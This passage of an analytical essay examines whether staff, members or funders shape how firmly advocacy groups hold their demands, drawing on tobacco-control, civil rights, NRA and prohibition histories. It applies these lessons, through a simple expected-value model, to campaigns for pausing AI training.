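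Whether groups had paid staff or volunteers does not explain who supported the deal, since the Cancer Society and the Lung Association had similar structures and took opposite sides. Single-issue groups were not firmer than the rest either. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids helped to write the deal, while Public Citizen, which worked on many issues, rejected it. Public Citizen's other work may have made it less flexible, because its founder, Ralph Nader, feared that if the tobacco industry escaped lawsuits, every other industry would ask for the same protection.

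Leadership made the quarrel worse. Pertschuk admits that Myers failed to keep important health advocates informed during the talks, and one activist told him that they heard from Glantz instead. Pickets outside the Campaign's office handed out "wanted" fliers with Myers's photograph, and opponents spread a false story that his group expected to make millions from administering the settlement.

The two sides probably split originally because they disagreed about what would happen without a deal. CorpWatch's *Dr. Stan Glantz on The Tobacco Settlement* quotes Glantz telling an interviewer in 1997 that the industry was "really on the ropes". If he was right, further lawsuits and local laws would win more than the deal offered. Myers saw a rare chance that might not come again. Many groups in the Save Lives coalition had beaten the industry in state and local campaigns, so they had good reason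 to share Glantz's view. Structure may have had an indirect effect, since groups that work in city halls tend to trust local action more than groups that work in Washington.

### Pre-emption in smoking laws

By 1998 the two coalitions agreed that federal law should not stop states and cities from passing stricter tobacco laws. The Save Lives coalition, which included Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, made this one of its founding demands. CancerNetwork's *ACS Takes Aim Proposed Federal Tobacco Bills* lists it among the Cancer Society's four conditions for a federal bill. Health groups had sometimes been less united about state laws.

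Tobacco companies had found it difficult to influence local councils and much easier to influence state legislatures. In 1985 they began urging states to take away local powers over tobacco, according to *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025). The resulting state laws often combined this pre-emption with weak smoking restrictions that had many exemptions. The companies usually had other organisations argue on their behalf that businesses in different towns should face the same rules.

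Health groups had good reason to consider such an offer, because a state law could protect workers at once in towns whose councils would never have acted. California's 1994 law was one of the more attractive offers because it banned smoking in most enclosed workplaces, though it also replaced local workplace rules. Large health charities such as the Cancer Society appear to have accepted the trade because the law covered so many workers, while Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights objected to its pre-emption of local rules. Researchers later found 16 loopholes in the law. Chakraborty and colleagues report that local governments had closed an average of six of them by 2018, so the law left cities some room to act.

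It is hard to say how often health organisations made this trade, because studies of pre-emption usually count laws without recording who agreed to them.

Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights had a particular reason to treat pre-emption as a red line. It grew out of Californian groups that lost statewide ballot measures in 1978 and 1980, then turned to city councils and began to win. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) describes three main arguments made by campaigners who share its view: the strongest smoking rules have usually appeared in cities first, companies have less influence there, and public debate over a local rule helps change what people think about smoking even before the rule takes effect.

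These arguments justify a firmer line on pre-emption than on other terms. A group that accepts a law with too many exemptions can return to its city council the next year, but if the law contains pre-emption, the group has given up the place where it was most likely to win. A red line on pre-emption is also easier to enforce than a demand for a "strong" standard, because members can check whether the bill overrides local law.

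A refusal of this kind can serve the organisation as well as its cause. A group that exists to pass local laws would have much less to do if states banned them, so Michels's theory also predicts that the group would resist pre-emption. We therefore can't tell from the group's firmness whether its leaders were protecting nonsmokers or their own organisation, and they may well have been doing both.

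The studies mostly support the campaigners, though less strongly than some summaries suggest. Mowery and colleagues found that at the end of 2001, the 18 states with pre-emption had an average of 34.8 local smoking ordinances each, compared with 80.8 in the other 32 states and the District of Columbia, but the difference was not statistically significant. California and Massachusetts had 1,177 ordinances between them, and without these two states the average for places without pre-emption falls to about 48. The share of places with fewer than ten ordinances was similar in both groups, at six of 18 with pre-emption and ten of 33 without it.

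The results for working conditions and opinions were somewhat clearer. After adjusting for cigarette taxes, spending on tobacco control and other factors, Mowery and colleagues found that fewer indoor workers had smoke-free workplaces in states with pre-emption, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.06). Smokers in those states were significantly less likely to support smoke-free rules. A single survey cannot show that pre-emption caused these differences, because legislators may have found it easier to pass pre-emption where smoking restrictions were already unpopular.

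Mowery and colleagues describe a study from Oregon, where a pre-emption law let existing local ordinances stand but stopped other towns from adopting strict rules. The study found that nonsmoking restaurant and bar workers had higher levels of a tobacco-specific carcinogen in their bodies in towns without strict rules than in towns with them. The towns that had acted early may have differed in other ways, but this is more direct evidence of harm than a count of ordinances.

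Chakraborty and colleagues followed states from 1999 to 2021, so they could see what happened after repeal. Louisiana had no local smoke-free workplace laws until it ended pre-emption in 2006, and 21 localities then passed them. In Illinois, two localities passed them during pre-emption and 27 after it. Across states, pre-emption was associated with fewer localities passing such laws (p = 0.002), though localities still did so in five of the 11 states that had pre-emption throughout the period. The figures depend partly on how researchers classify laws. Chakraborty and colleagues count California as pre-empted throughout, while Mowery and colleagues put it among the states without pre-emption.

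Structure probably explains the split over pre-emption better than the split over the 1997 settlement, if structure includes the level of government at which a group works. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights had paid staff, like the large charities, but its members' main successes were in city halls. The large charities also had lobbyists in state capitals, and for them a statewide law was a success even if it ended local campaigns. The two sides moved closer as the disadvantages of pre-emption became clearer. Campaigners began asking for clauses that expressly protected local powers, and from 2002 several states repealed their pre-emption laws, some while adopting stronger statewide rules.

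## Who moves a group's position: staff, members or funders?

The campaign histories rarely separate the influence of staff, members and funders, but some researchers have studied one of the three at a time. Nearly all of them looked at related questions, such as how much say members have, which issues a group works on, or how individuals react to a compromise, rather than directly measuring whether demands survive compromise.

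### Paid staff and members' influence

Michels and many later writers expected members to lose influence as an organisation hires staff. Heylen, Willems and Beyers (2020), in *Do Professionals Take Over?*, tested this by surveying national associations in Belgium, the Netherlands, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden, as well as EU-level associations. Their main analysis covers 2,061 organisations, of which only 456 were cause groups, such as environmental associations. The rest included business associations, professional bodies, trade unions and leisure clubs.

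When the organisations rated their members' influence over their positions on public policy, 41% answered "very influential" and only 3% "not at all influential". Although 81% of the organisations employed staff, senior staff decided the positions in fewer than 10%. A board decided in about 60%, and the members decided by vote or consensus in the remaining 30% or so. Staff-run groups whose supporters only send money, which McCarthy and Zald described in the United States, seem fairly rare among these European associations.

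The researchers then estimated how each feature of an organisation was related to its members' influence, holding the other features constant. The table shows their estimates, converted into changes in the odds of a higher rating.

| Feature | Comparison | Odds of greater member influence |
|---|---|---|
| Paid staff | About 17 employees, against fewer than one | 24% lower |
| Separate committees for specific tasks | Some, against none | No clear difference |
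| Regular contact with policymakers | High, against low | 38% higher |
| Government funding | Up to half of the budget, against none | 18% lower (weak evidence) |
| Government funding | More than half of the budget, against none | No clear difference |
| Type of organisation | Cause group, against business association | 37% lower |

(The paper describes the first result as a 76% decrease, but the odds ratio is 0.76, which is a decrease of about 24%.)

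The effect of staff depended heavily on how much the organisation involved its members in other ways, such as asking them for campaign ideas. The published coefficients imply that having many staff was associated with about 46% lower odds of greater member influence where involvement was low, and about 16% higher odds where it was high. Heylen and colleagues conclude that staff can strengthen members' influence, since somebody has to organise the meetings and consultations. But the 16% increase is small enough to be chance, so the evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that staff don't displace members who are already active.

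The researchers expected members to have less influence in groups with more contact with policymakers, reasoning that insiders need freedom from their members to bargain. They found the opposite, and explained afterwards that officials prefer to deal with groups that can show real support. This may be right, but groups with influential members might also find it easier to become insiders.

Because the survey took place at one point in time, it can't show whether hiring staff came before any loss of influence. The organisations also rated themselves, and directors may overstate how much control members have. The measure of involvement overlaps with the outcome, since one of its questions asks how important members are for "helping to influence public policy". *Member Influence and Involvement in Civil Society Organizations* (Bolleyer and Correa, 2020) separates the work members do for an organisation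 from their influence over its decisions. Without that separation, a campaign with 500 people handing out leaflets and no internal votes could look democratic.

Members can use their influence to support a compromise, as the Sierra Club's members did when they upheld the one over Diablo Canyon. A survey that found members losing influence to staff would therefore imply more concessions only if the members wanted to concede less than the staff did.

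### A Knoxville group that hired organisers

*Movement Professionalization* (Holland, 2004) follows a single group before and after it hired staff. Solutions to Issues of Concern to Knoxvillians (SICK) began in Tennessee in 1982 to oppose a $4 million cut in health care for poor residents. It later campaigned on telephone charges, fire stations, prenatal care and welfare. Large foundations supplied most of its money, but most of its active members were people directly affected by these problems.

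Holland interviewed 42 members and read the group's minutes and newsletters. SICK left its first grant in the bank for months because members were afraid of misusing it, then hired its first organiser in 1984. He suggested issues and the members voted on them. After he left, several organisers came and went, and the annual budget fell from more than $50,000 to less than $9,000. For almost a year around 1990 the group had no paid staff. Volunteers kept it running but could not take on new campaigns. It recovered after hiring a new director, declined again when she resigned in 1995, and recovered again under her successor.

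Holland concludes that paid staff helped the group survive and recruit. The order of events makes this plausible, but long-standing members had already become more active when they set out to find a new director, so their renewed effort may have caused both the hiring and the recovery. The membership figures are also hard to interpret. In the second recovery, the new director cut the mailing list from 800 names to 80, and the group then grew to 200 by 1997. It probably had more active members than before, despite the much shorter list.

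The members chose staff who shared the group's aims, and they monitored the staff's work. This may be one reason foundation money and paid organisers did not displace the members, and it resembles the survey's finding about active members. Staff still influenced the agenda. One director encouraged members to take up statewide issues, and another persuaded them to change the group's name despite some resistance.

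Holland was a board member during part of the period she studied, and many former members declined to be interviewed, so her account may overrepresent people who liked how the group turned out. She also studied the group's survival rather than its compromises. For example, the local telephone company reduced a proposed rate increase from $280 million to $39.4 million after SICK and others objected. Holland reasonably treats this as a success, but to judge the group's durability we would need to know whether it kept opposing the remaining $39.4 million.

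### Foundation grants to civil rights groups

To show that a foundation made a group more moderate, rather than choosing one that was already moderate, researchers need evidence that the group asked for less after the grant than before. Jenkins and Eckert's 1986 study of the civil rights movement fits the second explanation better. They compared the growth of foundation grants with the course of Black protest and found that the money mostly followed the protest, so funders had not created the movement. Holland summarises the study as finding that professionalisation had mixed results, and that professional groups often did useful work by "following up on the victories of the indigenous movement". Later work by Jenkins and Abigail Halcli, covering 1953 to 1990 and quoted in *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*, found that foundation support was "overwhelmingly reactive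 to indigenous protest activism".

Both studies describe a whole movement, which is their main weakness for this purpose. Evidence that funders reacted to protest shows who started the movement, but not who influenced its demands later. A foundation that arrives after a wave of protest can still change the groups it funds once they depend on its money.

The Ford Foundation's grants show how hard it is to tell whether a funder changes a group's position or chooses groups that already hold it. Between 1965 and 1970 Ford funded dozens of civil rights groups but gave by far the largest grants to two, according to Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement*, which looks like choosing. Robert Allen argued in 1969 that Ford's money had tamed the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and moved it from Black power towards Black capitalism, which would be a change in the group's aims. But some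 of CORE's leaders wanted Black-owned businesses for their own reasons, and Ford may have funded CORE because they did.

### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

The best evidence that a funder changed an organisation comes from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). Its main concern in the 1910s and 1920s was lynching, but it later became famous for the school segregation lawsuits that led to the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Francis (2019) argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that a foundation caused much of this shift. She calls the process "movement capture", in which private funders use their money to influence a civil rights organisation's decisions.

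The funder was the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Charles Garland, a young man who disapproved of inherited wealth, first refused a million dollars and then gave it away through the Fund, which began work in 1922. He told its board not to control the policy of any group that received the money. The Fund's first grants to the NAACP, of $2,500 and $865.50, paid for publicity supporting a federal anti-lynching bill.

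In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the only Black member of the Fund's board, advised the Fund on how to help Black Americans. He put the campaign against lynching first and equal school funding last. In May 1929 the Fund stopped accepting applications and decided to support only projects that its own board members or committees sponsored. A committee that included Johnson then proposed a large programme of lawsuits, but the smallest item in its budget of around $300,000 was $10,000 for the campaign against lynching.

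The committee had to reduce the plan to $100,000, and Francis uses letters from these weeks to show that the NAACP's leaders resisted. Walter White, a senior NAACP official, was slow to send the figures that the Fund's treasurer, Morris Ernst, wanted. Johnson told White that Ernst favoured "the legalistic ones" among the possible plans, but advised him to include the NAACP's own. When White finally sent a draft along the lines Ernst had suggested, he wrote, "I have no pride of authorship." In 1930 the board approved, by six votes to five, a plan that covered schools, railway cars, juries and housing but had no programme against lynching.

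Francis also coded the minutes of the NAACP's monthly board meetings from 1911 to 1940 by subject. Racial violence came up more often than labour, education or voting in every year until 1931, after which education rose sharply. The NAACP was vulnerable at the time because no foundation, and no donor of $1,000 or more, had supported it before the Garland Fund.

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of funded and unfunded groups, because Francis observed the same organisation before and after the grant. The NAACP did not put schools first before the grant, so the Fund can't have chosen it for that reason. The Fund was attracted by the NAACP's work against lynching, including a Supreme Court victory in 1923 for Black defendants whom a mob-dominated court in Arkansas had condemned to death.

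The legal historian John Fabian Witt, who wrote a book about the Fund, disagreed with Francis in a published exchange. According to Dan Ernst's summary in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020), Witt argued that the NAACP also subtly co-opted the Fund and turned its money towards plans the NAACP already had. Witt has since moved to a position between Francis's and his earlier one. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025), he describes "mutual remaking", in which the Fund brought labour and civil rights groups together and each learned from the other.

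Some facts support Witt. Johnson sat on the committee that wrote the plan, so the NAACP was on both sides of the negotiation. The Fund was also divided. Roger Baldwin, who had organised it, opposed the grant, as did Communist board members who preferred to fund their own party's groups. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (2025), Witt argues that the lawsuits grew out of a 1920s effort to organise Black workers, which would mean they were more than a funder's preference. Still, in a passage from his book quoted in ZNetwork's *A review of The Radical Fund*, he writes that the money "allowed its directors to put issues on the political agenda", which is quite close to Francis's claim.

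Another objection is that the NAACP simply did what it needed to stay solvent. Steven Teles has used this idea of organisational maintenance to explain how public interest groups deal with wealthy funders. Francis replies that this explanation is incomplete because it treats the decision as a neutral strategy and ignores the power that white funders held over a Black organisation. On the narrower question of what moved the NAACP's priorities, the two accounts are similar, since both imply that it would probably have made a different plan if the money had come without conditions.

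There are better reasons for doubt. An organisation that receives a grant for lawsuits about schools will talk about schools at its meetings, so the minutes partly record the work the grant created. The Fund also lost much of its wealth in the Depression and cut its promised $100,000 to an initial $10,000. Charles Hamilton Houston, the lawyer the NAACP hired to run the campaign, then chose to concentrate on education because he couldn't afford to do more. The campaign continued for two decades after the grant, which suggests the NAACP's own lawyers had come to believe in it.

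The NAACP never dropped its demand for a federal law against lynching. It lobbied for one throughout the 1930s, and the House passed bills in 1937 and 1940. The demand was therefore highly durable in the strict sense, even if the NAACP spent less time and money on it. A funder can move a group a long way by paying for different work, even when nobody has offered the group a compromise.

### Grants to environmental groups

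Foundations can also affect a movement by coordinating their grants, as the sociologist Tim Bartley describes in *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007). He traces the rise of forest certification, in which an independent body checks that timber comes from well-managed forests and lets sellers label it. In the 1990s several American foundations worked together to build up certification. Their grants supported the organisations behind it and also helped campaigners who used protests to make retailers buy certified wood.

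Some of the protesters these foundations funded were confrontational, so the foundations were not simply choosing moderates. Certification gave campaigners something definite to ask a company for, so the foundations didn't have to tell anyone to drop a demand. A group that had wanted to stop the logging of old forests could end up asking shops to stock a different kind of timber. But the study covers only one policy, and campaigners had their own reasons to turn to retailers, since governments had failed to agree on a forest treaty in 1992. Without a comparison with similar groups that received no grants, we can't tell how many would have made the same move without the money.

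Several of the small litigating groups that Bevington studied took foundation money and kept suing, which is further evidence that foundations don't fund only moderates. Their lawsuits produced results that funders could see, which may have made it easier for funders to support groups that refused to compromise.

### Moral conviction

Research on members has mostly studied individuals outside any organisation. In three studies for *No Compromise* (2017), the political scientist Timothy Ryan measured how far people saw their position on an issue as a matter of right and wrong. Those who saw it that way were more opposed to compromise, more inclined to punish politicians who compromised, and more willing to give up material gains. This held for both economic and non-economic issues. Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard* reports that moral conviction and the extremity of a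 person's position predicted refusal to compromise better than how important the issue was to them or how much it affected them.

A retired teacher who thinks large training runs are wrong could be less willing to settle for a transparency law than a programmer who opposes them because they threaten his income, even though she has no personal stake in AI.

*Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* (Delton, DeScioli and Ryan, 2020) extends this from opinions to behaviour, with three experiments in which people bargained over political policies with real payoffs at stake. Those with stronger moral convictions bargained more aggressively. The researchers argue that this helps explain why deals are harder to reach on some issues than on others. But they measured convictions rather than assigning them, so some other trait could have produced both the conviction and the aggressive bargaining.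 The participants were also strangers who had no colleagues to answer to and no organisation to keep going.

Convictions can change after a person joins a campaign. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American participants, that tested messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and non-moral arguments both persuaded people, but the moral ones made them see the issue in more moral terms and the non-moral ones in less moral terms.

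The researchers warn that moral messages may have the side effect of making people less willing to compromise. A group that tells its supporters every week that a practice is wrong may therefore be making it harder for itself to accept an offer later, while one that writes about costs and technical standards may be making it easier, perhaps without meaning to. Either could happen in a volunteer group or a professionalised organisation, although a group that cannot pay its workers has more reason to appeal to their consciences.

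These experiments suggest, as Jenkins's study of the National Council of Churches did, that firmness depends on the convictions of whoever makes the decision. None of them shows that members are more morally committed than staff.

### The 1977 revolt in the National Rifle Association

The National Rifle Association (NRA) is the standard example of members making an organisation less willing to compromise. Its leaders had accepted parts of the Gun Control Act of 1968. By the mid-1970s they planned to move the headquarters from Washington to Colorado and focus more on hunting and conservation. Many gun owners wanted the organisation to fight gun control instead.

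At the annual meeting in Cincinnati in May 1977, dissidents used its rules to propose changes from the floor. The members present removed most of the senior leaders, cancelled the move to Colorado, and gave members the power to elect the executive vice president, who ran the organisation. They elected Harlon Carter, who opposed gun control far more strictly than the man he replaced.

The revolt depended on members having a vote, as Hirschman's account of voice implies. But Carter had been the NRA's president in the 1960s and the first head of the lobbying arm it set up in 1975, and had resigned after the leadership dismissed dozens of employees in late 1976. The other main organiser, Neal Knox, edited gun magazines. So the revolt was partly a dispute within the professional leadership, in which the side that was losing appealed to the members and won. The members in the hall were a tiny fraction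 of the NRA's total of about a million, and nobody knows how the rest would have voted.

The new leaders also sometimes compromised. In 1986 the NRA supported a law that loosened many federal controls on gun sales, even though a late amendment banned civilians from buying newly made machine guns. It accepted the ban because the rest of the bill gave it much of what it wanted.

By the mid-1980s the NRA's membership had roughly tripled. People who joined after 1977 were joining an organisation known for opposing gun control, so a 1985 survey would have found that members wanted a firm line. Because the firm line had attracted many of those members, the survey alone would not have shown that member control had kept the NRA firm.

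### Who joins and what the structure does

If volunteer groups refuse more offers than professionalised organisations, it may be because giving members the decision makes them firmer, perhaps because they have to defend it in front of each other. The difference may instead come from selection, meaning that the people in the two kinds of groups already differed before they joined. People who dislike compromise may prefer to join volunteer groups, and they would have been just as firm anywhere else.

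There is some reason to think the second explanation matters. *The roots of intolerance and opposition to compromise* treats absolutism, the tendency to think in absolute principles, as a psychological predisposition that varies between people as well as between issues. Someone with this disposition may find it easier to give up weekends for a cause than to take a job that involves negotiating with legislators' aides. Selection also affects staff, since a director who likes making deals will look for an employer who wants deals made.

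The founder of a new group may not care which explanation is right, because a volunteer structure would bring both effects. But the answer matters a great deal to an existing organisation that wants to become firmer by changing its rules. If firmness comes from who joins, giving current donors a vote will not make the organisation firmer and may make it softer.

An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would recruit people who support the same demand and measure their moral convictions and absolutism at the start. Half would choose between a group whose members vote on every offer and a group in which one paid director decides, and the researchers would assign the other half at random. The directors would have to come from the same pool, or the experiment would partly measure the directors' convictions. After some weeks of campaigning, every group would receive the same offer, such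 as a real donation to the cause if it publicly endorsed a weaker measure.

Suppose that when people choose their groups, 70% of member-run groups and 40% of director-run groups refuse. When people are assigned at random, the figures are 50% and 45%. Random assignment makes the people in the two kinds of group similar on average, so the 5-point gap is the effect of structure. The other 25 points of the original 30-point gap come from who chose which group, or from people behaving differently in a group they picked. If the gap were also 30 points under random assignment, selection would explain none of it.

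Such an experiment would need many groups, because each group makes only one decision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 390 groups of each kind in the randomly assigned half. With five people in each group, that is about 3,900 participants, not counting those who chose their group. Separating the effect of pay from the effect of voting would take even more groups, since some would need a paid director whom the members can overrule and others an unpaid director whom they can't. A few weeks of campaigning also would not reproduce ten years of friendships or the fear of losing a salary that supports a family.

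A federation with many local chapters could run a cheaper experiment. For each offer, it would draw lots to decide whether a chapter's committee or its full membership answered. Over several offers, researchers could compare the committee's answers with the members' answers within each chapter. This would control for stable differences in who had joined, but it would test only the effect of letting members vote. The federation could also survey new members when they join and again a year later. It would have to include those who had left, because if the moderates resign, the remaining members will be firmer on average even if nobody has changed their mind.

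## Does refusing a compromise win more?

When a group refuses a compromise offer, it gives up a fairly certain small gain in the hope of a larger one. Whether that is a good bet depends on how much the offer is worth, how likely the group is to win its full demand if it accepts and if it refuses, and how often a weak law gets in the way of a stronger one. A refusal may also change what other groups in the same movement can get. Evidence exists on each point, but nearly all of it comes from movements unrelated to AI.

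### A worked example

Suppose a group's full demand, such as a pause, is worth *V*, and a compromise, such as a transparency law, is worth *C*. If the group refuses the compromise, it wins the full demand with probability *q* and otherwise gets nothing, so the expected value of refusing is *qV*.

If the group accepts, it gets *C* at once. With probability *L*, lock-in then closes the issue, perhaps because legislators think they have dealt with it. Otherwise, the group still has a probability *r* of winning the full demand, which would add *V* − *C*. Accepting is therefore worth *C* + (1 − *L*)*r*(*V* − *C*).

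If *V* is 100 and *q* and *r* are both 0.2, refusing is worth 20. Accepting a compromise worth 30 is then better even if lock-in is certain. If the compromise is worth only 5, accepting is worth 24 − 19*L*, so refusing is better once *L* exceeds about 0.21.

| Value of the compromise (*C*) | Accepting, with no lock-in | Accepting, with certain lock-in | Refusing is better if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
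| 1 | 20.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 24 | 5 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 28 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 36 | 20 | Never |
| 30 | 44 | 30 | Never |

Two people can agree about the politics of a bill and still disagree about whether to support it, because they disagree about AI and therefore about what the law would do. One might think the main danger is that a company will train a system nobody can control, and that publishing a safety plan would do almost nothing to prevent this. She might put *C* at 1, and then a 5% chance of lock-in is enough to make her refuse. The other might think accident reports would let officials catch most dangerous systems in time. He might put *C* at 30, and then no amount of lock-in would change his mind. Arguing about lock-in would not settle their disagreement.

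The example assumes that accepting a compromise changes the chance of winning the full demand only if lock-in occurs. Supporters of first steps often think accepting raises that chance, because a transparency law would create officials and records that a pause would need. If *r* is 0.4 and the compromise is worth 5, refusing is better only when *L* exceeds about 0.61. Opponents often think that a group that refuses keeps its supporters angry and its demand in the news. If *q* is 0.3 and *r* stays at 0.2, refusing is better than accepting a compromise worth 5 at any level of lock-in.

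In practice, *C* can be negative, because a bill that overrides stricter state laws could leave a group worse off than no bill. Legislators can also pass a bill without the group's support, in which case the group gets *C* and runs the risk of lock-in whether or not it accepts the offer. Its answer then matters mainly for its reputation and for the next bill.

### How often groups get what they ask for

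The best-known attempt to measure success is sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Gamson took a random sample of 53 groups from the hundreds that had challenged American authorities or employers between 1800 and 1945. The textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* explains that he recorded two kinds of success. A group won acceptance if its opponent came to treat it as a legitimate representative, and new advantages if it gained benefits it had sought. Of the 53 groups, 58% won at least one.

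This figure can't be used for *q*, though. New advantages could fall well short of the whole demand, so a group that settled for half would count as a success. A group that won only acceptance got no new advantages. Gamson also did not compare groups that refused an offer with groups that accepted one.

His findings on structure are more useful. Groups were more likely to succeed if they had central leadership and were bureaucratic, which he defined as having a written constitution or charter, a list of members and at least three levels of internal division. But in 1981 John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross reanalysed the data with better statistical methods and found that these features helped groups win acceptance but had no effect on whether they won new advantages. The textbook's explanation is that a centralised group has an identifiable leader for its opponent to talk to. If so, formal organisation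 may make a group more likely to receive an offer without making the offer any better.

Gamson also reported that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and that groups seeking to replace their opponents did worse than those seeking a change in policy. The first result may partly depend on the second, because a group that wants to overthrow an employer or a government tends to have many other demands. A pause on AI training would change what companies may do without replacing them, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would come closer to replacing a company that exists to build it.

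The sociologist Jack Goldstone challenged most of these conclusions in a 1980 reanalysis. After excluding groups that wanted to replace their opponents, he found no clear relationship between a group's organisation or tactics and whether it won new advantages. Success seemed to depend more on timing and tended to come during national crises such as wars and depressions. Gamson disputed the reanalysis, and 53 groups are too few to separate so many possible causes. Many of the groups also operated before radio, income tax or votes for women.

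If Goldstone was right, *q* depends mostly on events that a group doesn't control. The group's best strategy would then be to survive, with its demand intact, until a crisis makes legislators look for proposals. This favours formal organisations, which Staggenborg found last longer, provided they still want the same thing when the crisis comes. It also makes refusing a compromise less attractive for a group that would lose its money or members by doing so.

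Gamson found that 43% of the groups he studied went through a formal schism and that those groups were less likely to succeed, a result that Mirowsky and Ross confirmed. A compromise offer can cause a schism, as some theories about members predict, so a group may do better with the answer that keeps it together than with the one that otherwise seems best. But failure can also cause splits, and the association doesn't show which came first.

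Marshall Ganz, writing about the United Farm Workers, concluded that leaders choose better strategies when they must answer to the people they represent through regular, open meetings with real power, and when those people provide some of the funding. He had been one of the union's leaders, which gave him inside knowledge but also a reason to think well of how it made decisions. His argument supports letting members decide on offers, but it gives no reason to expect them to refuse more often, because accepting is sometimes the better strategy.

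No single approach works everywhere, either. Daniel Cress and David Snow studied fifteen organisations of homeless people. The successful ones either used disruption and had allies on the city council, or avoided disruption in cities that already had a record of responding to homelessness. The campaigns over fracking also suggest this, since activists in New York lost much less by refusing a deal than activists in Illinois would have.

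A group can also win something without meeting its own goals. The Townsend movement never got its $200 pension, but the textbook credits it with influencing the Social Security Act. Legislators who offer a weak law to calm a popular movement may pass it even if the movement's leaders reject it, and refusing is then worth more than *qV*.

### Whether weak laws stay weak

The main statistical support for lock-in comes from smoking laws. *The pattern of indoor smoking restriction law transitions, 1970-2009* (Sanders-Jackson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013) covers four decades of American laws on smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars. It uses a database owned by Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, which opposed the 1997 tobacco settlement. Of the new laws, 5,148 of 6,648 local ones (77%) and 115 of 158 state ones (73%) did not change in strength during the period. The researchers call the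 laws "sticky" and advise campaigners to pass strong ones the first time instead of hoping to improve weak ones later.

These figures count a complete smoking ban that stayed in place as an unchanged law, so they don't show a 77% chance that a weak law will be locked in. Suppose 100 towns pass laws and 77 of the laws never change. If 60 of those 77 were complete bans from the start, and no town weakened a ban, then 23 of the 40 weaker laws changed, which is more than half. If none of the 100 laws were complete bans, then only 23% of the weaker laws changed.

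Many of the laws were also recent. States had passed 91% of their existing laws in the last decade of the study. And a count of laws can't show which towns would have passed a strong law a few years after turning down a weak one, and which would have had nothing. Glantz, who co-wrote the study, had long argued against settling for weak laws. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but they don't fully support the advice.

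Other research on state laws shows more movement. *The Effect of Smoke-Free Air Law in Bars on Smoking Initiation* tracked rules for bars between 1997 and 2009 and found that most states started with exemptions, such as designated smoking areas, and gradually moved towards complete bans. *Stuck in Neutral* (Holmes, King and Babb, 2016) counted 21 states and the District of Columbia that brought in comprehensive laws between 2000 and 2009, before progress stalled. These findings are compatible with the "sticky" study, since 43 of its 158 state laws did change and a single state law can cover millions of workers. But they make it hard to believe that a weak smoking law usually prevented a stronger one.

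Pre-emption is a stronger form of lock-in, though some states eventually undid it. Mowery and colleagues report that states adopted new pre-emptive smoking laws fastest in the mid-1990s, and that Delaware became the first state to repeal one in 2002. Eight others followed, but North Carolina repealed pre-emption only for some settings. At the end of 2011, 12 states still pre-empted local smoking rules in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants. Courts in Kentucky and South Carolina ruled that state laws that many had thought pre-emptive did not prevent local smoke-free laws.

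A weak state law can be improved in more ways if it doesn't pre-empt stricter local rules. Louisiana's smoke-free law, which took effect in 2007 after the state had ended pre-emption, exempted bars and casinos. New Orleans was able to adopt its own comprehensive rule in 2015, but bar workers there had waited eight years for protection, and those in towns that passed no rule waited longer.

This kind of delay matters more for some demands than for others. A smoking ban that comes eight years late still protects everyone who works in a bar afterwards, but an AI pause delayed that long might come after the system it was meant to prevent. A pause group could reasonably treat a long delay as complete lock-in, and so infer a higher value of *L* from the same history than a health charity would. Urgency also counts against refusing, because a group that refuses may wait eight years for a better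 offer too, and *q* is lower if there is little time.

### The Anti-Saloon League

The Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned to prohibit alcohol in the United States, accepted many partial laws and then won its full demand. Howard Hyde Russell, a minister, founded the League in Ohio in 1893, and it became a national organisation two years later. It was a professional single-issue group. Paid superintendents ran the state branches and raised money from Protestant congregations, whose members had little say in strategy. The League supported candidates of either party who voted its way, even those who drank.

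For its first two decades the League mostly asked for local option, which let the residents of a township, city or county vote to close their saloons. In 1904 Ohio's governor, Myron Herrick, insisted on weakening one of its bills. The League accepted the weaker law and then campaigned against Herrick. He lost the next year's election, although most of his party's other statewide candidates won. Ohio extended local option to whole counties in 1908.

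In 1913 Congress overrode a presidential veto to pass the Webb-Kenyon Act, which prohibited shipping alcohol into a state against that state's laws. Later that year the League announced it would seek a constitutional amendment for national prohibition. A small majority of the House voted for one in December 1914, short of the two thirds needed. Congress approved the Eighteenth Amendment three years later, and enough states had ratified it by January 1919.

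In the terms of the worked example, the League acted as if *L* were low and *r* high. The laws it accepted help explain why this worked. Local option did not stop a state from going further, and a vote to close a county's saloons showed its legislators what their voters wanted. People could still buy alcohol in the next county or order it by mail, and the League used this obvious gap to argue for the next law. Accepting a compromise without these features would have been riskier. The League could also deliver votes, which let it punish politicians who stopped halfway, as it did Herrick, and a group that can't deliver votes doesn't have this option.

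The Anti-Saloon League kept pursuing prohibition, although Michels's theory suggests that a staff-run organisation would settle for local option and spend its time enforcing it. The League persisted perhaps because its officials had strong religious convictions and its donors had given money for prohibition. For twenty years it asked for less than its final aim, so it would score poorly on a strict measure of durability based only on its bills, even though its name and speeches were better evidence of what it wanted.

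The Prohibition Party was less flexible. It had run candidates on a platform of complete prohibition since the 1870s, and many of its members disliked local option because it let a majority vote for something they thought wrong. The party never won much more than 2% of the vote for president. But this is not a fair test of refusal as a strategy, because American elections put any third party at a disadvantage, and the League would probably have done badly too if it had run candidates.

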